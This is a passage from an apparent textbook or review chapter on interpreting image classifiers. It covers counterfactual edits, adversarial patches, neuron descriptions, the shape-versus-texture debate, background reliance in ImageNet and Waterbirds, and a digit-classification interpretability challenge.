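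Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity and by dropping some if it has little. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18s had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes and probably had little spare capacity. But the two studies also used different measures, and a count of effective features doesn't include how much their directions overlap. A wide network could store more features and still have smaller harmful overlaps, much as some of the toy networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. To test whether capacity or the choice of measure explains the difference, researchers could apply both measures to ResNet-18s of several widths, all trained on ImageNet with attacks of the same strength.

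## What do visible edits to an image reveal?

An imperceptible perturbation can turn "wok" into "frying pan", but nobody can tell from the noise what has changed. Researchers can also look for a change that people can see: what visible edit would make the network answer B instead of A? An image with such an edit is called a counterfactual explanation. For an image $x$ that the network assigns to class A, the aim is to find

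$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde x}\ d(x,\tilde x)\quad\text{such that}\quad z_B(\tilde x) > z_c(\tilde x)\ \text{for every other class } c,$$

where $d$ measures the size of the edit. Adversarial perturbations also meet this condition, so each method needs some way to keep its edits realistic enough for people to recognise.

### Swapping regions between photographs

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take the replacement from a "distractor", a real photograph of class B. They look for the region of the original photograph that would move the network furthest towards B if it looked like some region of the distractor.

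The swap takes place inside the network. The main experiment used a VGG-16 trained to recognise 200 species of bird, whose last convolutional output is a 7 × 7 grid with 512 channels at each position. The search copies all 512 activations from one position in the distractor to one in the original, then runs the rest of the network to get the log-probability of B. It tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of positions, keeps the swap that makes B most probable, and repeats until the network predicts B. This is a form of patching in which a search selects the activations to replace.

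As in an adversarial attack, raising B's log-probability is much the same as raising its logit relative to A's, as long as A and B share nearly all the probability.

When one photograph showed a crested auklet and the alternative was a red-faced cormorant, the search selected the beak in both. In other pairs, it found head plumage, yellow wing spots and wing colouring. The network had mislabelled a red-winged blackbird as a bronzed cowbird, probably because the red spot on its wing was hard to see. The search helped to explain this mistake, because the best swap towards the correct species copied in a red spot. Some swaps were harder to interpret, such as one that replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs.

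The copied activations come from a real bird, but the combination may not be realistic. Goyal and colleagues also paste the corresponding pixels together to illustrate the swap, but the network never classifies that composite image. The activations at each grid position depend on a large area of the photograph, so swapping a "beak" may also copy information about its surroundings.

On average, it took 5.3 swaps to change the prediction to a similar species and 7.4 to change it to a random one. The published bird pictures show only the best single swap, so a highlighted beak is usually only the most effective of several swaps needed to change the prediction. The best position to swap in the original photograph stayed the same 78% of the time when the distractor was replaced with another photograph of the same species, but only 42% of the time when it was replaced with one of a different species.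 This is a good sign because the explanation should depend more on the other species than on the particular distractor. However, the two swapped regions were near the same body part in only 20% of cases.

*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) addresses this by allowing swaps only between matching parts, and reports explanations that are 27% more semantically consistent than those of a competing method. *SCOUT* (2020) criticises Goyal and colleagues' method because its regions sometimes include irrelevant cues such as the background, but a background is irrelevant only if the network ignores it. If the network recognises cormorants partly by the sea behind them, a swap that copies the sea correctly shows this, and allowing swaps only between matching parts would hide it.

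Goyal and colleagues also used the swaps to teach 26 graduate students to tell pairs of bird species apart. Test accuracy was 78.8% with the swaps as feedback, 74.3% with Grad-CAM maps and 71.1% with no explanation. The evidence for a real difference is weak, since the advantage over Grad-CAM reached only a 51% confidence level. Even a clear result would mainly have shown that the swaps point to places where the birds differ, and the network may or may not rely on those places.

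### Attributes drawn by a generator

*Explaining in Style* (Lang and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative model to draw changes that are awkward to show by swapping regions, such as slightly larger pupils. The method, StylEx, builds on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. In this kind of model, one network, the generator, makes images while another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real photographs. This pushes the generator to make more realistic images. Changing one of StyleGAN2's internal "style coordinates" often changes a single visible property of the image.

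A generator trained only to make realistic images might leave out the details a classifier uses, so Lang and colleagues include the classifier in the training. An encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a vector. From this vector and the classifier's output $C(x)$, the generator redraws the photograph as $x'$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + D_{\text{KL}}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big].$$

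The first term rewards realism, the second is a standard StyleGAN2 regulariser, and the third keeps the redrawn image close to the original. The last term penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images.

A search called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that affect the classifier's output. To find what makes a cat look more like a dog to the classifier, it takes images labeled "cat" by the classifier, raises and lowers each coordinate, and measures how the "dog" logit changes. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase. It then sets aside the images on which this change alone had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest. For the cat and dog classifier, the top attributes included an open or closed mouth, the shape of the eyes, and pointed or dropped ears.

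Lang and colleagues measured how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the label, using 1,000 random images:

| Classifier | Labels flipped by StylEx | Labels flipped without the classifier in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Eye disease or none | 100% | 0% |

The classifier has to be part of the training. Without it, the generator in the retina experiment drew only healthy eyes. For cats and dogs, the researchers needed 40 attributes to flip the classifier's decision on 94% of the images. They explain this by the large visual differences between the two animals. So the ears and mouth affect the decision, but they are a small part of what separates the classes.

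The researchers tested whether people could recognise the attributes by asking them to match animations that changed the same attribute. For cats and dogs, people were right 93% of the time, compared with 65% for coordinates chosen by an earlier method. This shows that the changes look consistent, but something else in the edited images might still affect the classifier. The generator can satisfy the last term of the loss by drawing details that matter to the classifier, but perhaps also by adding faint patterns that act like an adversarial perturbation. If an edit visibly drops a cat's ears, some of its effect on the classifier could then come from a pattern nobody can see.

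Lang and colleagues also applied AttFind to a classifier of 200 bird species and found attributes that raise the score for "Brewer blackbird". Like TCAV, the search uses the logit of one class, so it doesn't show what separates that species from a similar blackbird.

### Edits by diffusion, inside a fixed region

Several later methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. To steer the process towards class $y$, a method adds the gradient of the classifier $f$ to the model's own direction:

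$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log f(y\mid x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly noisy image at step $t$. The first term moves it towards realistic images, the second moves it towards the target class, and $s$ sets the balance between them.

An ordinary classifier gives poor gradients on noisy images because it wasn't trained on them. A method called DiME addresses this by computing the gradient on a cleaned-up version of the image. Another method, DVCE, also uses gradients from a second classifier that resists adversarial perturbations. This probably makes the edits more recognisable, but some of the visible changes may reflect the second classifier's features instead of those of the classifier under study.

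Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, argue that diffusion methods change too much of an image at once. When they used one of these methods to turn a jay into a bulbul, another kind of bird, it altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Any of these changes could have caused the new prediction.

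The RCSB method changes only a chosen region of an image, using a model trained to fill in missing parts of images. A person can draw the region by hand, or the program can choose it by adding up Integrated Gradients attributions within small square cells and keeping the cells with the highest totals. The program starts from a partly noisy version of the original region, so the new content keeps much of the old structure. At each step, it estimates what the finished image will look like and computes the classifier's gradient on that estimate.

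Sobieski and colleagues tested RCSB on a ResNet-50 with three pairs of similar animals. They measured realism by FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images in the activations of a separate network and is lower when the sets are more alike. For zebras and sorrels (chestnut horses), RCSB had an FID of 8.0 and flipped 94.7% of the labels, compared with 33.1 and 57.8% for DVCE. RCSB's FID is lower partly because it left about nine-tenths of each photograph unchanged.

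The researchers also tried other ways of choosing the region. These are the shares of images for which the label flipped:

| Region that RCSB could change | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attributions, 10% of the image | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| The animal, outlined by another network | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Random shape, 10–20% of the image | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
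| Random shape, 20–30% of the image | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

Sobieski and colleagues present the results for random shapes as evidence that the method is versatile. The results also show that a change of label proves little about the edited region. A generator that follows the classifier's gradient can usually change the label by editing a region that wasn't chosen for its importance, though many of the random shapes must have covered part of the animal. In one photograph, the researchers turned a cat into a tiger by changing only its paws, and also by changing only its snout.

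Some researchers argue that confining the edit to a fixed region shows with certainty whether the new prediction depends on the bird's head or its feathers. This is correct about the location, but colour, texture and outline can all change within the region at once. Like a saliency map, the explanation therefore doesn't show which of these properties affected the prediction.

### From bees to flies

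Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, use a generator to suggest a hypothesis, which they then test with real photographs. They start with BigGAN, a generator of ImageNet-like pictures, and search for a change $\delta$ to its internal activations that makes its output an effective adversarial patch. In the simplest version, the patch is a square covering a sixteenth of the photograph. The search minimises

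$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{class}}\big(f(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,B\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\Big],$$

where $A$ inserts the patch into photograph $x$ at location $l$ after a distortion $t$, such as a blur or rotation. The first loss is low when the classifier $f$ answers B, and the second discourages fine-grained noise. The random distortions serve the same purpose as in feature visualisation.

Their main example is a patch that makes a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies. Optimising the pixels directly produced a fine-grained pattern without recognisable objects, whereas the generator's patch contained coloured circles. The circles suggested that the network treats a bee accompanied by colourful balls as a fly. To test this, they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network gave "bee" a probability of 55% before the edit and "fly" a probability of 97% afterwards.

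These probabilities imply that the edit had a large effect. Before it, "fly" had a probability of at most 45% and was behind "bee", which had at most 3% afterwards. Even allowing for rounding, the logit difference moved by at least 3.5 towards "fly", so the flip can't have happened only because the original photograph was a close call.

It is less clear how often the traffic light works. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches for this pair and tested on 50 photographs. They show the six photographs where the probability of the target class rose most and give averages for those six, but they give no success rate for all 50. Choosing the best six can make a useless patch look good. Suppose a patch shifts the logit difference by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between photographs. The six largest of 50 shifts would still average about 1.6. Casper and colleagues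 call this evaluation a proof of concept. The evidence for patches taken from the activation atlas is firmer, because Carter and colleagues gave a success rate over all the photographs they tested.

The researchers generated 100 patches that were effective on many kinds of photograph, printed the best ten, and photographed each next to nine different objects. The network gave the target class an average probability of 31%. When they instead pasted small photographs of a target class into other images, its average probability was 0.24%. The generated patches must therefore contain something much more effective than an ordinary picture of the class. This is a good reason to check any hypothesis about them with natural objects.

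Optimising the patch on images of bees also made a difference. Feature visualisations of "fly" alone showed little sign of anything like a traffic light. A possible explanation is that coloured circles favour "fly" mainly when the image already contains a bee, so a method that looks for evidence of one class in isolation could easily miss them.

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022), a follow-up, introduces SNAFUE, a program that searches natural images for effective patches without human interpretation. It reproduced all the successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that its developers knew of. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) counts nine of them and notes that such attacks are much easier when the two classes are related. Automation makes it possible to test many more pairs of classes. But while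 a changed label supports a person's prediction that pasting in a traffic light will change it, when a program finds ten patches that work, someone still has to guess what they have in common and test the guess on other patches.

### Edits derived from descriptions of neurons

The hypothesis can also come from inside the classifier. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe each neuron by a logical formula and use the formulas to design edits. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. For each channel, they marked the positions where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and compared this map $M$ with human labels for objects, parts, colours and scenes. A formula $L$ combines these labels with AND, OR and NOT, and its score is the overlap between the two areas divided by their union:

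$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}.$$

If a neuron is strongly active at 100 positions and a formula covers 200, with 60 in common, the score is 60/(100 + 200 − 60) = 0.25. The search begins with single labels and repeatedly extends the ten best formulas. The average score rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten labels, but most formulas still match their neurons only loosely.

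Mu and Andreas then looked at the neurons that feed directly into the logits after pooling, focusing on those with the largest weights for each class. One that supported "swimming hole" was described as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". When they coloured the water in a swimming hole blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". The same happened in many of the other networks they tried, which suggests that the association comes from the training data. A neuron that supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the ResNet-18's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", but this didn't happen consistently in other networks.

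The researchers also varied the size and position of the pasted pictures. The igloo worked fairly reliably unless it was very small, while an edit that changed "street" to "fire escape" was less reliable. These checks make it less likely that a result depends on one particular size or position, but they don't show how often the edits work on other photographs.

Like the baseball pasted into a photograph of a whale, the igloo may not have acted through the neuron whose formula suggested it. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their descriptions as causal proof. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, add that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, so an edit could work through moderate activations that the formula doesn't cover. Patching the neuron's original activations back in would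 help show whether the neuron is responsible in both cases.

The formula explains why blue water would weaken "swimming hole", but not why "grotto" wins. Blue water might support "grotto", or "grotto" might already have been the runner-up.

### Whether the visible change caused the flip

A pasted traffic light also covers part of the photograph and adds sharp edges. Researchers can control for these effects by pasting an unrelated object of the same size in the same place, much as Carter and colleagues compared their atlas patches with random noise. To find out which property of the traffic light matters, they could paste in a grey traffic light, and coloured balls without the casing. If only the coloured versions produce flies, that would support the hypothesis about colourful balls.

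Generated edits need further controls because a generator tends to change correlated features together. If most dogs with dropped ears in its training data also have long fur, it may lengthen the fur whenever it drops the ears. If the predicted class then flips, either change could be the cause, even if people credit the ears. Researchers could restore the original fur and leave the ears dropped, then do the reverse, and compare the logit differences. The baseline should be the generator's unedited reconstruction instead of the original photograph, since redrawing the picture may itself shift the score.

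To rule out invisible patterns, someone could make the same visible change without using the classifier's gradient, for example by editing the ears by hand. If the hand-drawn ears have no effect, the generated ones probably worked through something else. It would also help to repeat the whole procedure with a classifier that has learned different features. If the generator drops the ears whichever classifier guides it, the ears reveal more about the generator's idea of a dog than about either classifier. (Networks with planted triggers allow a stricter test, because the right answer is known in advance.)

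Even a flip that passes all these tests shows only that the edit is sufficient to change the classification in the photographs tested. Suppose a traffic light adds 4 to the logit of "fly" relative to "bee", but only one in 10,000 photographs of bees and flies contains anything like it. Pasting one in would change many classifications from "bee" to "fly", yet a network that ignored traffic lights would make nearly the same decisions on ordinary photographs. The traffic light might also activate a unit that normally responds to part of a fly, such as its large eyes. In that case, the edit has exposed something the network uses all the time.

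Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by finding the units that the traffic light activates most and ablating them on unedited photographs of bees and flies. A large change in the logit difference would show that the units matter in ordinary cases. If the difference barely changes, the traffic light has revealed a real weakness of the network but very little about how the network usually tells a bee from a fly.

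## Do networks separate classes by shape, texture or background?

A traffic light that makes a network label a bee as a fly is one cue for one pair of classes. Researchers have also asked which kinds of cue convolutional networks rely on in general. The best-known answer is that they recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people use shape. This answer comes from an experiment with pictures in which shape and texture deliberately conflicted, and other researchers now dispute what the experiment measured.

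### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and clock. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, such as a close-up of elephant skin. All four networks in the study classified every source image correctly.

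The researchers then combined the two kinds of image by style transfer, which changes an image's pixels until a trained network's activations meet two targets. In a deeper layer, the activations have to match those of the cat photograph position by position, which preserves the outline. In several layers, the image also has to match the elephant skin's Gram matrix,

$$G_{kl} = \sum_p a_k(p)\,a_l(p),$$

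where $a_k(p)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$. Each entry measures how strongly two channels are active together, added up over the whole image. It preserves the kind of pattern but not its location. The result is a cat covered in wrinkled grey skin. A ResNet-50 gave the original photograph a probability of 71.1% for "tabby cat". It gave the combined picture 63.9% for "Indian elephant", and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

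People saw each of 1,280 such pictures for 300 milliseconds and chose one of the 16 categories. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same categories. They then calculated

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ and $n_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the picture's shape and its texture. The shape share was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. For the other three networks it ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet).

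The formula ignores answers that match neither class. When Hermann and colleagues ran the test on their own ResNet-50, its answer matched the shape for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture for 48.4%. The shape share is therefore 11.7/60.1 = 19.5%, which leaves out the other two fifths of the pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a ResNet-50 can learn to classify images by shape. They re-rendered every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape share of 81%.

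They then tested a modified ResNet-50 that can use only windows of 9 × 9 pixels. When trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, it put the correct class among its top five answers 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the full network. On the repainted images, its score was only 10.0%. So tiny patches contain enough information to classify many ImageNet photographs, but this doesn't show that a network that can use larger areas relies on tiny patches.

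### Where the preference comes from

Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause of texture bias in the training. They first tested whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn than texture, by training them to name one or the other in ambiguous images. When the images were large letters made up of small ones, AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letters (shape) at least as accurately as the small letters (texture). The architecture therefore doesn't seem to prevent networks from learning shape.

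Data augmentation, which means altering the training images at random to add variety, had a much larger effect. Standard training uses random crops that may contain as little as 8% of a photograph. A crop like that often cuts off most of a cat's outline but leaves plenty of fur. When the researchers used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape share rose by about 9 points. Distorting the colours, blurring the images and adding noise also raised it, and the effects added up:

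| Training of ResNet-50 | Names the shape | Names the texture | Shape share | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Also with crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Also with stronger augmentation and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

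The network got better at using shape, because it named the shape more than three times as often as before. The rise in its shape share alone would not show this, since that share can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising textures. However, the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points, which suggests that texture is useful for telling ImageNet's classes apart.

Replacing convolution with attention, the operation that transformers use, made little difference. A network with attention had a shape share of 20.2%, and an otherwise similar network with convolution had a shape share of 23.2%.

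The list of classes may also cause the preference for texture. ImageNet has many dog breeds with similar outlines, so a network may need to learn fur patterns to separate them. If so, training without class labels should weaken that preference. The evidence is mixed. A ResNet-50 trained to detect how far an image had been rotated had a shape share of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels, but another label-free method lowered the share to 14.4%.

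### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the contradictory pictures because style transfer copies colours and small contours along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture class covers more of the picture than the shape class. They add that people in the original study answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

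Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy falls. To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid disrupts local shape as well, such as the form of an eye or an ear. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely spares strong edges, reduces texture, and converting the photograph to greyscale removes colour. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories. These are the shares of the original accuracy that remained:

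| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, with a vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

(An appendix gives the same figures for people and the basic ResNet-50 as plain accuracies. The difference is less than 5 points, because both classified over 95% of the unaltered photographs correctly.)

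Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape. In 88% of ImageNet's classes, a ResNet-50 lost more accuracy when they shuffled each image's tiles than when they smoothed its texture. They also conclude that better training makes networks less dependent on local shape.

However, the shuffling removed more of the shape information than the filter removed of the texture. By the researchers' measurements, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the shape information, while the filter left 52% of the texture. Even a network that relied on both cues equally would be expected to lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it, but in the main comparison they don't correct for how much of each cue they removed.

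Shuffling the tiles also creates a grid of sharp edges, so as a control, the researchers laid similar grid lines over unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 6.9% with the tiles shuffled. The lines could therefore account for up to half of the loss from shuffling, although they also disturb shape a little by interrupting some contours.

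Part of the dispute arises because researchers define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues define texture as fine surface detail and repeating patterns, and count a small contour as local shape. A network that recognises cats by their eyes and the direction of their fur could therefore look texture-biased in the first study and shape-reliant in the second.

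### How both results can be true

Even with agreed definitions, the two designs measure different things. Contradictory pictures, in which shape and texture point to different classes, show which cue the network follows, while suppressing a cue shows whether the network can still classify a picture correctly when the remaining cues point to the right class.

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a ginger cat, and these invented numbers are the contributions to the cat's lead over two other classes:

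| Cue | Lead over "elephant" | Lead over "fox" |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | +3 | +3 |
| Texture | +4 | +0.5 |
| Colour | 0 | −1 |
| Total | +7 | +2.5 |

Replacing the cat's fur with elephant skin changes texture's contribution to the cat's lead over the elephant from +4 to −4. The cat is now 1 behind the elephant, which counts as a decision by texture. The second experiment removes one feature at a time from the original photograph. Without texture, the cat is still ahead of the elephant by 3 and the fox by 2. Without shape, it is 4 ahead of the elephant but 0.5 behind the fox, so the label changes. This counts as reliance on shape, even though the network and photograph are the same. The results differ because the first experiment adds evidence for an elephant, while in the second the closest rival is a fox.

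In a 2026 reply, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues criticize both designs. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the contradictory pictures. People agreed fairly well about the shapes but poorly about the textures, with scores of 0.73 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. If people can't tell what a texture is meant to be, a network's failure to name it reveals little about the network's preferences.

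The result also depends on which classes the networks can choose from. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all classes, the answers matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%. When they restricted the choice to a preselected set of classes, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape share of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second. The pictures and networks were the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the set of allowed classes.

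They briefly criticize Burgert and colleagues, writing that the suppression test doesn't fully account for low-level texture and still depends on ratios. The first point fits the fact that the filter leaves about half of the texture in place. The second seems less serious, because Burgert and colleagues also report accuracy on unaltered photographs, so a reader can tell a network that uses both cues well from one that uses both badly.

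Kim and colleagues propose a test set, REFINED-BIAS, with separate images for shape and texture. It has ten groups of classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each image scores 1 divided by the correct class's rank among all the network's answers, so a correct class in fourth place scores 0.25, and these scores are averaged. The average measures how well a network can use each cue when the cue is clear. Because the classes were chosen for having one dominant cue, the test set can't show which cue a network uses for a class that has both.

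### Backgrounds that vote

Separating an object from its background is easier than separating its shape from its texture. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect, fish and vehicle, to make ImageNet-9. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They released the test images with a public challenge for other researchers' classifiers.

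Their main measure compares two versions of the test images. One puts each object on a background from another photograph of its own class, and the other uses a background from a random class. Both versions have rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the edges can't explain a difference in accuracy. Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower on the random backgrounds for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained on just the nine classes.

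Backgrounds also carry a lot of information. Networks trained on images without the object classified about 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this may come from the size of the hole left by the object, since a network trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of images correctly when the object was removed.

In a harsher test, Xiao and colleagues looked for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, the network classified the object as the background's class with at least one background. That figure partly reflects how many backgrounds they tried, so the result for a single background is better evidence. With the most effective background from the insect photographs, a ResNet-50 classified 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

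They also estimate that an ordinary network needs the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. They count an image if the network gets the original right but fails when the object has a random background. The estimate is probably too high, because a random background usually adds evidence for a wrong class as well as removing evidence for the right one, just as the elephant's skin does on the cat.

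### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto matching and mismatched backgrounds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took the birds from a collection of 200 species and the backgrounds from a collection of scenes. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

The dataset has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. The average stays high because the rare groups are so small. A group with 56 of 4,795 images is 1.2% of the total, so misclassifying 40% of it lowers the average by only about half a point.

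More recent figures are similar. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026), which also traces the background's influence from layer to layer, reports 96.8% on average and 75.8% in the worst group for ordinarily trained models. Both figures are means over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, so they are not results for a convolutional network alone.

How much a network relies on the background also depends on general training settings. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. When they stopped training early, it fell to 6.7%. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. These settings prevented the networks from fitting every training image, and the images they failed to fit were apparently the rare ones with misleading backgrounds. Training to minimise the worst group's loss instead of the average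 loss, combined with early stopping, raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%.

A low worst-group score may partly reflect species that are harder to recognise, as well as reliance on the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group, and the worst-group accuracy of most training methods dropped notably. It also includes results for a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so some of the original errors may come from mislabelled images. Putting the same birds on a plain background, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, isolates the background's effect better.

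### Cues nobody planted

Researchers know which cue to test in Waterbirds because they put it there, but in ImageNet they first have to find the cues. For each class, Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient ImageNet*, rank the units before the last layer by their average contribution to the class's logit. They then show people the photographs that most activate each top-ranked unit, with heat maps of where it is active, and ask whether the unit responds to the object or to something that accompanies it. They also use the heat maps to locate the same cue in other photographs, then add noise to the highlighted area and measure how much accuracy falls.

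Neuhaus and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, use combinations of units instead of single ones, and test the cues on photographs that don't contain the object. For example, one combination that raises the "hummingbird" logit responds to bird feeders. The photographs that activate this combination usually show hummingbirds too, so the researchers couldn't yet be sure that the feeder itself was a cue. They collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and ImageNet classifiers often labelled these "hummingbird".

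This is good evidence that a feeder can be enough to produce the label "hummingbird", and the test needs no generated or pasted images. But ImageNet has no class for bird feeders, so the network has to assign the image to some other class, and even weak evidence for "hummingbird" might give it the highest score. The test also doesn't show whether feeders help the network tell hummingbirds from other garden birds, because feeders might raise the logits for those birds just as much.

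### What separates one particular pair

Whether a network uses shape, texture or background therefore depends on which two classes it has to separate, which other classes it can choose from, and how researchers remove the cue. Burgert and colleagues list "zebra" among the classes that depend unusually little on local shape, presumably because the stripes remain visible when the tiles are shuffled. Stripes would help to distinguish a zebra from a chestnut horse, which has a similar outline. They would help less to distinguish it from a tiger, where the shape of the head and legs ought to matter more. A single texture score for "zebra" averages over both comparisons.

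Backgrounds probably matter less for telling similar classes apart, since woks and frying pans both appear in kitchens. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues expected a network trained on finer classes to pay more attention to the objects. Training on 144 classes instead of nine reduced the accuracy lost to random backgrounds by only 2.3 points, to 13.3 points. But they measured this loss on the nine broad classes, so the small change doesn't show how much the background helps to separate similar classes, such as two breeds of dog.

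Researchers could use the images and filters they already have to measure which cues the network uses to separate the two breeds. They would track the difference between the two breeds' logits while removing each cue in more than one way and at several strengths. If the difference shrank whenever the fur became smoother but hardly changed when the background did, that would be evidence that the network relies more on fur texture than on background to separate these breeds, though it may use different cues for other classes, such as elephants.

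## Can the methods recover a rule that is already known?

Suppose researchers ran that test on the two breeds and concluded that the network relies on fur. They couldn't check this against the true rule, because nobody knows what rule an ordinary network has learned. A second method might support the conclusion, but both methods could share the same mistake. Some researchers therefore choose a rule, train a network to follow it, and test whether anyone can recover the rule from the network.

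### A secret rule for handwritten digits

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He replaced each image's usual label with one of two new ones, assigned by a secret rule. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper explains that he wanted people to work on a problem they hadn't picked themselves, because he thought that in too many studies, researchers chose networks and tasks that suited their methods.

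The rule depends on an image's distance from one particular picture of a "1". This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. Images at a medium distance get one label (called "middle" here), and images that are closer or farther get the other ("outer").

Casper published the trained network but not the labels. He told solvers that there were two labels, that the network got 95.58% of the test images right, and that one sentence could state the rule. His last hint was the picture of the "1".

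Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn started at the end of the network, where 200 neurons feed two logits. They subtracted one label's weights from the other's, as in the wok example, to see which label each neuron pushes the decision toward. They then plotted the neurons' activations for all the images using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. Two directions accounted for about 90% of the variation, and the points formed a V. Images that the network labelled "middle" lay at the corner, and those it labelled "outer" lay along the two arms. So the network seemed to have two separate ways of reaching the label "outer".

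Feature visualisations of whole directions were hard to interpret, so the solvers made one for each neuron. Many of these showed either a "1" or its negative, with black and white reversed. The neurons that showed a "1" were active along one arm of the V, and those that showed the negative were active along the other. The picture from the hint lay at the tip of the first arm. When the solvers gave the network the negative of that picture, the result lay in the direction of the second arm.

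All the neurons that mattered made the network more likely to answer "outer". The network answers "middle" when neither group of neurons is active enough, so it has no feature for "middle" to visualise.

After some trial and error, the solvers found a score that predicts the network's answer:

$$s = \sum_i x_i\,(c_i - \tfrac12),$$

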